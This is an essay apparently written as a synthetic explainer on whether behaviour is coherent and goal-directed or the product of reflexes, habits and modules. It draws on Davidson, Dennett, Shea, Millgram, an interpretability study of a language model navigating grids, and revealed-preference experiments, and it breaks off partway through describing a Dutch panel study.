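# Is behaviour coherent purposeful action, or the work of reflexes and special-purpose modules?

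## What the dispute is about

People ordinarily explain what someone does by what that person believes and wants, a method philosophers call folk psychology. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett states its founding idea, that a thinking creature does whatever it believes will get it what it wants. The method also assumes that beliefs and wants are consistent and persist over time, so that someone who wanted a house in March still wants one in April and has not spent the deposit in between. On a rival view, behaviour comes from reflexes, habits and specialised mechanisms, each of which does its own job when something triggers it. If so, a person's conduct is only partly unified, and some of its apparent unity is a story the person makes up afterwards.

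A woman driving to work brakes when the car in front slows. At the third roundabout she turns left, as she does every weekday. It is payday, and at lunch she moves £400 into an account for a house deposit. Her behaviour can be described in terms of goals. She brakes because she wants to avoid a crash, turns left because she believes that the road leads to the office, and saves because she wants a house and thinks that this is how to get one. It can also be described in terms of triggers. The brake lights ahead make her foot move, the sight of the roundabout makes her hands turn the wheel, and payday prompts the transfer, as it did last month. Both descriptions fit the facts. Goals look like the better explanation if roadworks block the left turn and she still arrives on time by another road, but triggers look like the better one if she sets out for the dentist on her day off and ends up in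 the office car park.

Much of daily life seems to fit both descriptions. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing, whether habit had triggered it, whether they were carrying it out habitually, and whether they intended it. By these reports, 65% of the behaviours were triggered by habit, 88% were carried out habitually, and 76% matched an intention. Since 65% and 76% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the behaviours must have been both triggered by habit and in line with an intention.

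Those are people's own accounts, though, and people may be poor at noticing habit. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping among 809 adults and coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet people tended to overlook it when they explained what they did. If participants in the week-long study also tended to overlook habit, the 65% is more likely too low than too high.

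### Coherence, and over how long

Coherence is the degree to which a creature's beliefs, preferences and actions fit together and do not undo one another, at one time or across time. It can fail in three ways. Beliefs can clash with one another, as when the driver believes that the bridge will stay shut until June and also that she will cross it on Monday as usual. Preferences can clash too, as when she would rather drive than cycle, rather cycle than take the bus, and rather take the bus than drive, so that whichever she picks, she would prefer another. And actions can clash with beliefs and preferences together, as when she wants the house more than anything else the money could buy, believes that buying it depends on this month's £400, and spends the £400 on a weekend away. If she no longer wants the house, spending the money this way is not incoherent. This last kind of incoherence includes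 failing to take the means to one's own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* accordingly discusses means-end reasoning both as a norm of coherence and as a matter of what one has reason to do.

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, a paper on what would make an AI system an agent, the philosopher Nicholas Shea keeps the notion of unity deliberately loose, requiring that an agent not act in a self-undermining way. In his example, he wants both food and his friends' good opinion, so he holds back at the buffet. He would undermine himself if he gave up food for their good opinion at one moment and their good opinion for food shortly after, because each act would defeat the purpose of the other.

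Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue in *Coherence and Incoherence* that coherence requires some support between attitudes, not just an absence of conflict. A belief that Lima is in Peru and a wish for a new kettle do not conflict, but nobody would call them a coherent pair. If they are right, a set of reflexes that never interfered with one another would be free of incoherence but would still lack much of what people mean when they call someone's conduct coherent.

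What counts as coherence also depends on the timescale. Over seconds, it means that a driver's foot leaves the accelerator as it moves to the brake. Over days, it means that the driver does not switch between ranking money above leisure and leisure above money for no reason. Over years, it means that saving for a house leads to buying one. A gambler may have steady hands and a careful plan for tonight after ten years of broken resolutions, and someone who has saved without a lapse for fifteen years may still take the wrong turning most Saturdays. A finding about one timescale is therefore poor evidence about another, and much of the dispute seems easier to resolve once each side specifies its timescale.

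### Purposeful actions, reflexes, habits and modules

An action is purposeful if a creature performs it because of the result it expects, and adjusts it when that expectation or the value of the result changes. Experimenters have turned this definition into a test. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019), a review of how actions and habits combine, counts an action as goal-directed if it responds to changes both in whether it still causes its consequences and in what those consequences are worth. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) uses nearly the same two criteria, requiring that the behaviour reflect knowledge of what the action leads to and that the creature want that outcome when it chooses.

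None of this requires the creature to reflect on its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that there are two kinds of purposive action, one done without awareness of reasons and one done because the agent is aware of them. A definition that covers both is useful here because the dispute is partly about behaviour simpler than deliberate human action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that philosophers who start from deliberate human action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

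A reflex is a fixed link from a type of stimulus to a type of response, regardless of what the result is worth. In *The Principles of Psychology* (preface dated 1890), James (1918) argues that reflex and voluntary actions shade into one another. His example is hearing "All aboard!" as he enters a station. His heart stops and then palpitates, and if a cinder gets into his eye, he blinks; both responses are reflexes. If he stumbles, his hands shoot out to break the fall, which he calls semi-reflex because a person could learn to do it better or to suppress it. Running for the train is voluntary, since he learned to do it and has the purpose in mind beforehand.

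A habit is a learned link from a situation to a response, and it persists for a time after the person stops wanting the result. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, gives the example of standing at the same point on the station platform. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) uses an after-work beer to show how habit differs from purposeful action. If Tom drinks the beer to get drunk, any drink with the same effect should do, whereas a habit depends more on the setting than on the effect.

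But a habit can serve a purpose. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes a regular tea drinker for whom teabag, hot water and pouring have become one unit, "make tea". She may have a reason for choosing to make tea, but the steps then follow without further thought. This fits the view in *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024) that a given response lies somewhere on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control, and it helps explain how the same behaviour could be both habitual and intended in the week-long study.

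A module is a specialised mental mechanism, but the term has two senses that are easily confused. In the strict sense, which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module's main feature is encapsulation, meaning that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. *Modularity of Mind* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives the standard example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even after one has measured them. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defends a looser sense, in which a module is any mechanism with its own function, encapsulated or not. This would include a mechanism for weighing one goal against another. The claim that the mind consists of modules therefore casts considerable doubt on the coherence of behaviour if "module" is meant strictly, but very little on its own if the term is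 meant loosely.

Purpose and coherence are different, and something can have either without much of the other. A thermostat never undoes its own work, but few people would say it has purposes. A person may act for a clear purpose at ten o'clock and for an opposite one at eleven. Shea also claims that the risk of incoherence grows with the complexity of the mechanisms that choose and control behaviour, because one output has more chances to defeat the aim of another. He regards substantial incoherence as normal in human beings. Evidence that people are often inconsistent therefore does not show that they lack purposes.

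### The person and the parts

Suppose neuroscientists traced every movement of the driver to some circuit, and none of the circuits wanted a house. Would it follow that she did not want one? Cognitive scientists distinguish personal-level descriptions, which are about the whole person who remembers, prefers and decides, from subpersonal descriptions, which are about her parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this distinction to Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969). For example, a well-known model of working memory divides mental arithmetic among three components: a store that rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles images and spatial movement, and a third component that coordinates them. The person does the sum, though no component does it alone. This is not a flaw in the model, because its purpose was to explain a complex ability by simpler ones.

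Some philosophers accuse psychologists of a "mereological fallacy", assuming that a word that fits a whole must also fit its parts. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things enough like guessing and deciding to justify stretching the words. Whoever is right, it is also a mistake to infer that a person lacks a purpose just because none of their parts has it, so a list of reflexes and modules isn't enough to show that behaviour lacks purpose.

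Bennett proposes a "unity condition": talk of a creature's goals is legitimate when one goal unites a class of its behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A thermostat fails this condition. It can be described as trying to keep the room near 68 degrees, but the rule that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70 covers everything it does. A chameleon that catches flies would also fail if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained all of this behaviour. An animal passes if it gets food by running, climbing, digging and keeping still, in response to sights, smells and sounds. Thousands of mechanisms may be at work in it, but the goal of getting food unites their operations because on each occasion there was evidence of a way to get it. So on this account, behaviour can be purposeful even if many mechanisms produce it, but not if a single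 simple mechanism produces all of it.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, by Bennett's condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no real goals. Bennett replies that this is correct if only one kind of stimulus produces the movement, but that the creature meets the condition if many different cues do. The reply seems fair, though it leaves many cases in between, and Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree. He is less sure about what must be happening inside the animal. In *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett 1991), he imagines finding that an animal's brain held thousands of interrelated mechanisms, one for each pairing of input and output, with no single item responsible for the pattern. He asks whether we would still say that the animal had the belief. He writes that he is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?", but he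 leaves the problem unsolved.

The parts still matter because of how they connect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a proposal that a capacity belongs to a person when it is suitably integrated into their behaviour. For example, English speakers consistently say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house", which is a reason to credit them with a grasp of adjective order even if they have never noticed it. How much integration is enough, and whether reflexes count towards it, are open questions.

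### What would tell the two pictures apart

The usefulness of a behaviour does not show that it is purposeful. James noticed that blinking, putting out one's hands in a fall and running for a train are all appropriate, so an observer who judged by appropriateness alone would find intelligence in all three. Finding a goal that fits is not enough either, since with a little ingenuity one can invent a goal for almost any behaviour after it has happened. An observer has to name the goal first and then look for behaviour that a set of triggers would not produce.

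One test of purpose is whether behaviour changes when the value of its result changes. Suppose that the driver inherits a house. If she was saving the deposit only to get a house, she should stop the monthly transfer or find another use for the money; if payday was the trigger, £400 will go on moving for a while. Psychologists run a controlled version of this test, called outcome devaluation, with animals and people. A prompt change is good evidence of purpose, but a failure to change is less informative, because it could be due to habit or she may not have taken in the news or thought about the account since.

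Another sign of purpose is finding new means to the same end. James contrasted iron filings, which will press forever against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who climbs the wall between him and Juliet. He took this ability to be the mark of mind, but he also reported a case that complicates the idea. A headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one, though sometimes it merely waves the right stump in the air. Some physiologists of the time concluded that the spinal cord had purposes. One could equally conclude that a second reflex takes over when the irritation continues. One substitute movement is therefore weak evidence of purpose. A wide range of substitutes, including some for obstacles that neither the animal nor its ancestors had met, would be much harder to explain as backup reflexes.

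Stable trade-offs between goals are the most direct evidence of coherence over time. If the driver gives up a £300 weekend in March to save for the deposit, then raids the deposit for a similar weekend in April, though her pay, plans and tiredness haven't changed, it becomes doubtful that one ranking lies behind both choices. Bennett points out that we can ascribe desires to an animal only if they have some constancy of this kind. An animal that wanted food an hour ago may not want it now because it has gorged, which is a change we can trace. If its basic desires shifted quickly with no outward sign, nobody could predict or explain its behaviour. Stability alone could still come from a crude rule, such as one response that always overrides another. A choice that shifts smoothly with the amounts at stake, so that a £30 outing wins where a £300 one loses, would be more telling.

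The last observation is that one belief can be used across many tasks. Bennett imagines an animal that calls out whenever a dark patch appears in a clear sky. To test whether this is just a response to a stimulus, he would keep the patch and vary everything else. If the call turned out to follow dozens of unrelated sights, sounds and smells that had in common only that each was evidence of a predator, it would be simpler to say that the animal thinks a predator is near. The same reasoning applies to what a creature does with its information, which Bennett illustrates with an invented object that animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts, depending on their needs. When the driver hears that the bridge has shut, she leaves earlier, takes the other road, warns a colleague and puts off a delivery, and it is hard to believe that each of these actions has a separate trigger. But a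 belief may leave some processes unaffected. Someone who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure and found them equal will, if asked to cut two strips of wood to match, cut them to the same length, even though the lines still look unequal to her.

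## Why ascribing beliefs and desires assumes coherence

Some philosophers think we have to assume that a person's beliefs and desires mostly fit together before we can say what she believes or wants. If they are right, experiments could show that people are less coherent than they seem, but not that someone's beliefs and desires mostly fail to fit together. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of this argument.

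### Davidson on interpretation

Endlessly many pairs of belief and desire could explain a single action, such as the driver's payday transfer of £400 into a savings account. She may want a house and believe that the money will help her buy one. She may want to hide money from her husband and believe that he never looks at that account. Or she may want to give to charity and believe, wrongly, that the account belongs to one. However odd a belief we give her, we can find a desire that would make the transfer sensible in light of it. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is another action we have to explain. We can take "I'm saving for a house" at face value only if we know what she means by the words and assume that she wants to tell the truth.

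An interpreter can narrow the choice by looking at more of what she does. She reads property listings, asks the bank about mortgages and turns down a holiday because of the cost. Many pairs of beliefs and desires fit each of these actions on its own, but a wish for a house makes sense of all of them, while a wish to give to charity does not. The extra actions help only if we assume that the same beliefs and desires lie behind them all. If she could want a house at noon and have forgotten it by one o'clock, each action could have its own pair, and none would be evidence about the others. So an interpreter has to assume that she is largely consistent, at least across the behaviour he uses as evidence.

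According to *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws*, Davidson concluded from this that nothing people say or do could be good enough grounds for ascribing a plainly contradictory belief to them. If we ascribe one, we have misinterpreted them. He called this standard a "constitutive ideal of rationality", and an interpreter who follows it must be ready to revise any single ascription so that the whole makes sense. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes the evidence as everything the person does and says. Davidson held that if two theories of her beliefs explain all of it equally well, it is indeterminate which is correct.

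Consistency alone, though, does not tell an interpreter which of a person's reasons she acted on. The driver might want a house and also want to hide money from her husband, yet save only because of the house. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents this as Davidson's ground for treating reasons as causes, since we often have many reasons for doing what we did, but only one of them is the reason we did it. He had defended the causal view since 1963, against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as the orthodoxy of the time.

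Davidson argued that someone with beliefs must actually be coherent, and not just that we can't help describing her that way, because what a belief is about depends on its place among other beliefs. He asked whether some of the ancients really believed that this earth was flat, if they had no idea that it was one of several cool bodies circling a hot star. On this view, someone with no coherence at all would have no beliefs with a definite content. Even if that is right, it leaves open how many other beliefs a person needs. It seems natural to say that the ancients did have beliefs about the earth, and that many of those beliefs were false.

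People also act against their own best judgement and deceive themselves, as Davidson accepted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a posthumous collection of essays. In her introduction, Marcia Cavell explains how he accounted for this. A mind can contain several partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories, and a state in one of them can cause something without being a reason for it. The driver judges that, all things considered, she should save the £400, but she books a weekend away. Her wish for a rest caused the booking, while her overall judgement somehow had no effect. Similarly, a person can hold two contradictory beliefs if she keeps them apart, though she cannot believe the contradiction itself.

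This is a large concession, close to the view that a person holds several separate bodies of belief. Coherence now has to hold only within each structure, and the argument about interpretation does not determine how big a structure has to be. In *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, Gibson (2010) argues that one can conceive of modules so irrational that they challenge the principle of charity, the rule that interpreters should interpret people as rational. Davidson could reply that a module's states are not the person's beliefs, but then his argument would not limit how disorderly the person's modules might be.

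### Dennett's intentional stance

Davidson also thought that a creature has no thoughts unless it has the concept of a mistake, which it can get only by communicating with others. That excludes Bennett's animals. Daniel Dennett kept the link between rationality and interpretation but dropped this restriction. His *intentional stance* is a way of predicting what people, animals or machines will do.

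Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from how its program works. In practice it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. This approach, called the intentional stance, involves working out what a thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs or purpose, and then predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. The last step assumes coherence, because no prediction follows from desires that cancel one another out.

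Dennett also claims that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. The driver believes the bridge has shut if treating her as believing it lets us predict which road she takes, whom she rings and when she leaves. It doesn't matter whether anything in her brain resembles a sentence about a bridge. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the stance allows several interpretations to be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

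On this view, whether she has a mind doesn't depend on what her observers find convenient, because they can't choose whether their predictions come true. If everyone who treats her as wanting to reach the office by nine finds her at the beach, they have misread her. If every other reading of her fails as badly, Dennett would have no grounds for crediting her with beliefs.

### Shea on unity of purpose

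Davidson and Dennett both tie having beliefs to a pattern in behaviour as a whole. For realists, by contrast, beliefs and desires are particular internal states that represent things, and a creature could have each of them whether or not it fits with the others. One state in the driver might represent a house as worth having and another might represent a weekend in Paris as worth the same money, with nothing to resolve the conflict. Shea concludes that instrumentalism, unlike realism, has a coherence requirement built in. He thinks realists should add one to their account of what an agent is.

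Shea writes about artificial agents. Some AI researchers count a system as an agent if its behaviour reliably brings about certain outcomes, which already requires some coherence. Others look for internal representations of goals and calculations about how to reach them. Their accounts leave out coherence, although Shea grants that the more sophisticated mechanisms they describe tend to promote it.

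Shea's buffet example shows why he thinks the omission matters. Suppose the bread rolls would give a diner 2 units of pleasure but lose him 5 units of his friends' respect, while the salmon would give him 6 units of pleasure but lose him 3 of respect. He eats the rolls and, a few minutes later, refuses the salmon. Had he done the opposite, he would have done better by both of his goals, gaining more pleasure and losing less respect. No fixed exchange rate between pleasure and respect could have led him to make both choices. Eating the rolls makes sense only if a unit of respect is worth less than 0.4 units of pleasure to him, and refusing the salmon makes sense only if it is worth more than 2. Yet he may have calculated each choice perfectly by the rate he was using at the time. Shea concludes that a system without some mechanism for keeping its trade-offs fairly stable will be bad at achieving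 any of its goals, however well it calculates from moment to moment.

The example shows that incoherence puts a creature at a disadvantage, but not that an incoherent creature isn't an agent. Shea allows for this by treating agency as a matter of degree, one dimension of which is how sophisticated a system's coherence mechanisms are. It is less clear that realists can avoid assuming coherence at an earlier stage, when deciding what a creature's states represent. Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea's own theory of representation settles what an internal state represents only by appeal to pragmatic considerations. If she is right, what a state represents depends partly on what makes an explanation useful, and such explanations are probably most useful when the creature's states are coherent.

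### Inventing a goal to fit

A sceptic could object that this makes coherence too easy to ascribe. Whatever the driver does, we can say her goal was to do exactly that, so nobody would ever count as incoherent.

Rajcic and Søgaard show that the problem can arise in a formal measure, proposed by MacDermott and colleagues. The measure counts behaviour as directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that it is the best way to achieve the goal. A mouse that wanders at random in a maze scores lowest for wanting the cheese, and a mouse that always makes the one best move scores highest. But if there is no cheese, every route is equally good, and a wandering mouse does as well as a mouse could. The same is true of a stone that wants cheese and cannot move. MacDermott and colleagues answer these cases by proving that, by their measure, nothing can be directed towards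 a goal that it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They argue that whether the mouse's choices "affect" this result depends on how one sets up the model.

These goals are flawed because they don't rule out any behaviour. If a mouse would count as pursuing the black hole whatever it did, we can't use that goal to predict what it will do. The goal of doing exactly what one did rules out a great deal, but nobody can state it until afterwards.

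Goals invented to fit the behaviour are more troublesome. Suppose that the driver saves in March and raids her savings in April. If she wants a house in months with thirty-one days and a weekend away in the others, she has been perfectly coherent. This explanation can be checked, since it implies that she will save in May and splurge in June. But if she doesn't, someone can always invent another goal that fits. We avoid doing so because we prefer to ascribe simple desires that stay the same unless something changes them. That preference seems reasonable, but it makes how coherent she turns out to be depend partly on which goals we were willing to consider.

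### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Watching a mouse head straight for the cheese doesn't settle whether it wants this piece or any piece, or whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Any goal can be made more specific in this way, and they see no general method for telling a broad goal from a slightly narrower one. Goals are even harder to identify when other agents are involved. If a second mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and to decide which, the first mouse has to reason about what the second is thinking about the first.

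They don't expect looking inside a system to help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that systems can pursue the same goal in so many ways internally that there is no common sign of it. This seems a broad conclusion to draw from networks that only sorted points into groups, and from raw weights alone, when one could also examine the activity inside a system while it runs.

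In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floor to mazes. The model made worse moves on bigger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

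Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to work out what the model took each cell to contain. The decoded maps had about 70% of cells right and placed the model and the goal roughly where they were. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were best moves on that map. Among the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. We would expect such mistakes from a creature that acted sensibly on false beliefs, such as a driver who heads for a bridge because she hasn't heard that it has shut.

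There are reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- The moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87% when averaged over grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they had forced a blurry map to give one exact position each for the model and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but allowing more candidates probably also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.
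- Some of the 57.9% is presumably luck, because on open floor two of the four possible moves are often equally good. In mazes with a single route, where luck should help less, the figure was 37.4%.
- When they tried to change the map inside the model, editing one layer at a time had no effect on its moves. Only edits across every layer at once did. So the map is there to read, but it remains unclear whether the model steers by it.

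Arghal and colleagues also put a key in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have had a second goal of collecting keys, which interfered with the first. Arghal and colleagues suspect instead that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can't tell from the moves alone which explanation is right, and this is the sort of case Rajcic and Søgaard had in mind.

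Even so, I would not read the study as support for their conclusion.

 

Researchers trained the probe on the real contents of the grids, not on the model's moves, so the map and the moves might not have matched. Researchers can therefore measure how well actions fit beliefs, given a goal. Here the goal came from the instructions, and discovering an unknown goal would be much harder.

### Millgram's segmented agents

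Elijah Millgram doubts that agents need to be unified. On the standard view, as Millgram (2013) describes it in *Segmented Agency*, an agent has combined its goals and judgements into a single consistent pattern and acts in keeping with it. He thinks this misdescribes human beings, whom he calls "serial hyperspecializers". People learn the standards of one way of life, live by them for a time, and then often have to move to another where those standards are useless.

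His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. These have served him well, but now he needs to drop them all and leave the country, and following them would not lead him to do so. If he leaves, his decision is as clear a case of thinking for oneself as any. A theory on which people govern themselves only by acting from their settled policies has trouble explaining how this could be his own decision.

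Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, takes agency to be the ability to stay on course despite interference, and argues that this can require changing one's goals. A politician may serve the same constituents for decades by regularly replacing his aims and even his principles. Different kinds of agent do well in different surroundings. A social climber at a royal court has nothing left to pursue once a revolution has abolished the nobility. Someone guided by whether things feel as if they are going well can find new goals, but is easier to trap in an addiction. Millgram concludes that we should stop looking for an ideal agent by which to judge the rest. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* cites a related position, which he has called "pluralism about action", as a view that would seem to undermine attempts to draw substantial conclusions from the essence of agency.

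But the professor needs a good deal of coherence to escape. He has to believe that the train goes to the border and that he will be safer on the other side, want to live more than he wants to keep his library, and not unpack his suitcase every evening. Otherwise, nobody could interpret his actions as an escape. Millgram's examples are good evidence against requiring unity over a whole life, and against supposing that a more unified person is always more of an agent. They do little to weaken the argument that an interpreter needs coherence over days or weeks. They also don't refute Shea, who asks only for relatively stable trade-offs. The professor's priorities change because his situation has, whereas nothing changed at the buffet between the rolls and the salmon.

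### A condition of having a mind, or a fact to measure

An agent seems to need some coherence to have beliefs and desires, or at least for anyone to have grounds to ascribe them. If nothing the driver did at one moment had any bearing on what she did at the next, Davidson and Dennett would say she had no beliefs. A realist could say she had internal states that represented things, but they would be of little use to her. None of these arguments shows that much coherence is necessary, and Davidson's divided minds and Millgram's professor suggest that the amount required is fairly modest.

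It seems to be a question of fact how much more coherent than that a person is, though the answer depends somewhat on which goals one considers. An observer who is too charitable can easily get it wrong. Suppose the driver says that the bridge will stay shut until June and that she will cross it on Monday. A charitable listener decides that she must mean two different bridges. If he does this every time, he will never catch her in an inconsistency, and his judgement that she is coherent will not be evidence that she is. He needs to work out what she believes and wants from one set of observations, then check his conclusions against others that could prove him wrong. Arghal and colleagues did this by taking the map from inside the model and comparing it with the moves. Economists do it with choices alone, by testing whether any single ranking of the options could account for everything a person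 has bought.

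## How consistent choices are

Economists call their test revealed preference because it infers a buyer's ranking of options from choices rather than reports. A stable ranking rules out certain combinations of purchases, so an economist who finds one of these combinations can, without knowing what the buyer wanted, reject the idea that the buyer has such a ranking.

### Two orders that contradict each other

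Suppose a café charges £2 for a coffee and £1 for a tea, and a customer buys four coffees and two teas over the week. The next week coffee costs £1 and tea £2, and she buys two coffees and four teas. Each week she spends £10, although the other week's order would have cost only £8.

This looks wasteful, and it is also contradictory. With the £2 left over in the first week, she could have added a third coffee to the cheaper order. Three coffees and four teas are better than two coffees and four teas, assuming she likes coffee. She took four coffees and two teas instead, so she must rank her first order above her second. The same reasoning applied to the second week shows that she ranks her second order above her first, so no single ranking can explain both choices.

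The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Write pₜ for the prices on occasion t, xₜ for the bundle of goods she chose and pₜ·xₜ for what it cost. By choosing xₜ, she directly reveals a preference for it over any bundle x she could have afforded, meaning any x for which pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x. She indirectly reveals a preference for one bundle over another if a chain of direct preferences leads from the first to the second. GARP requires that if she has revealed a preference for xₛ over xₜ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ was not cheaper than xₜ when she chose xₜ, so pₜ·xₜ ≤ pₜ·xₛ. As Nitsch (2022) puts it, someone who has paid extra for one thing over another should never choose the other instead, unless the first is now more expensive.

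The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this condition exactly when the person could have made them all by maximising some utility function, which scores bundles by how much she likes them. The condition doesn't restrict what she likes, so she can prefer tea to champagne, or giving money to others to keeping it herself.

She may also have stopped liking coffee between the two weeks, in which case she hasn't contradicted herself. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking for all the choices in one sitting and then carrying out only one of them, picked at random. *GARP for Kids*, by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, describes an older study without this safeguard, in which Battalio and colleagues changed the prices in a psychiatric hospital's shop from time to time and recorded what the patients bought. Between 5% and 50% of the patients contradicted themselves,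 depending on how one treats errors in the records, but some of those patients' tastes may have changed between purchases. The modern method measures consistency over a few minutes more reliably, but it can't measure consistency over months.

### Afriat's index

People who make enough choices will probably break GARP somewhere, if only by a slip of the mouse. Afriat's efficiency index, a number between 0 and 1, measures how badly they break it. It ignores small savings. For a given fraction e, the test counts a person who bought xₜ at prices pₜ as preferring xₜ to x only if x would have cost no more than that fraction of what they spent, so that e(pₜ·xₜ) ≥ pₜ·x. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains.

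At e = 0.9, the test treats the café customer as if she had £9 to spend each week. The order she turned down cost £8, so her choices still contradict each other. At e = 0.8 she has £8, exactly what the other order cost. With no money left over, she might have been indifferent between the two orders, so her choices no longer contradict each other and her index is 0.8. Harbaugh and colleagues interpret the shortfall from 1 as the share of her money that she wasted, here 20%.

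Her index can be no higher than her worst contradiction allows, so she will still score 0.8 even if she shops for another year without contradicting herself again. But someone with a dozen trivial contradictions can score almost 1, so it helps to know how many contradictions a person made as well as her index.

### What a random chooser would score

A high consistency score means little if a low one was hard to get. If the café had raised the customer's budget every week and left its prices alone, no two of her orders could have contradicted each other. Contradictions are possible only when budgets cross, so that each allows something the other rules out. Ordinary shopping data rarely reveal inconsistent choices, partly because market prices move too little, as Harbaugh and colleagues point out. Adding more choices also makes the test harder to pass, because each new budget is another chance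 to be inconsistent.

Economists compare people's choices with simulated random choices from the same budgets, a check Bronars devised in 1987. If most of the simulated choosers pass the consistency test, it is too easy to show that people choose consistently.

Animals that eat less of a food when it becomes harder to get may have a stable ranking of foods, but their behaviour is weak evidence for one. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87% of rats and 81% of pigeons ate less of a food when it took more lever presses to get, after the experimenters had adjusted the animals' total allowance to compensate. As *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, notes, Becker showed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random from what they can afford also buy less of a good when its price rises, because the higher price removes some of the options that contained a lot of it.

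### What people score

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports an experiment on generosity in which 176 economics students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. A token could be worth more points to one student than to the other, so giving the other student one point cost between a quarter of a point and four points, depending on the budget. Each point was worth ten cents.

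Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the revealed preference axioms, and three had an index below 0.95. Of 50,000 simulated random choosers, 78% broke the axioms on the eight budgets that most students saw, and 95% did on the eleven budgets that the last group saw. In simulations that drew at random from real students' choices, the rates were 76% and 86%.

Many of the students passed by following a simple rule exactly: 40 kept everything, 25 split the money equally, and 11 gave all the tokens to whoever would get more for them. Anyone who follows one of these rules exactly will satisfy GARP automatically. But of the 100 students who followed none of them exactly, 82 didn't contradict themselves either. Most of them seem to have had a steady view of how much another person's money was worth to them.

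Harbaugh and colleagues ran a similar test in 2001 with undergraduates and with children in Oregon aged about 7 and about 11. Each page of an eleven-page booklet listed three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. Participants circled their favourite on each page, knowing they would take home their choice from one of the pages. The last row of the table gives the results of a simulation that drew choices at random from those the participants had made.

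| Group | Number | Average violations | No violations | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Aged about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choosers | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the youngest children did far better than chance, and the eleven-year-olds did about as well as the students. Between 7 and 11 the number of violations halved but the index hardly changed, so the younger children's extra mistakes must have been mostly small ones. The more consistent eleven-year-olds did not have clearly better marks in mathematics, but the study had marks for only 37 eleven-year-olds and could easily have missed a link.

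*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), the largest of these studies, tested 1,182 ordinary adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts by choosing a position on a line. Adding a point to one account might mean giving up two or three in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out only one of its two accounts, with each equally likely to be chosen. A cautious person would therefore split her points between the accounts, while a bold one would put them all in the account where she could get more.

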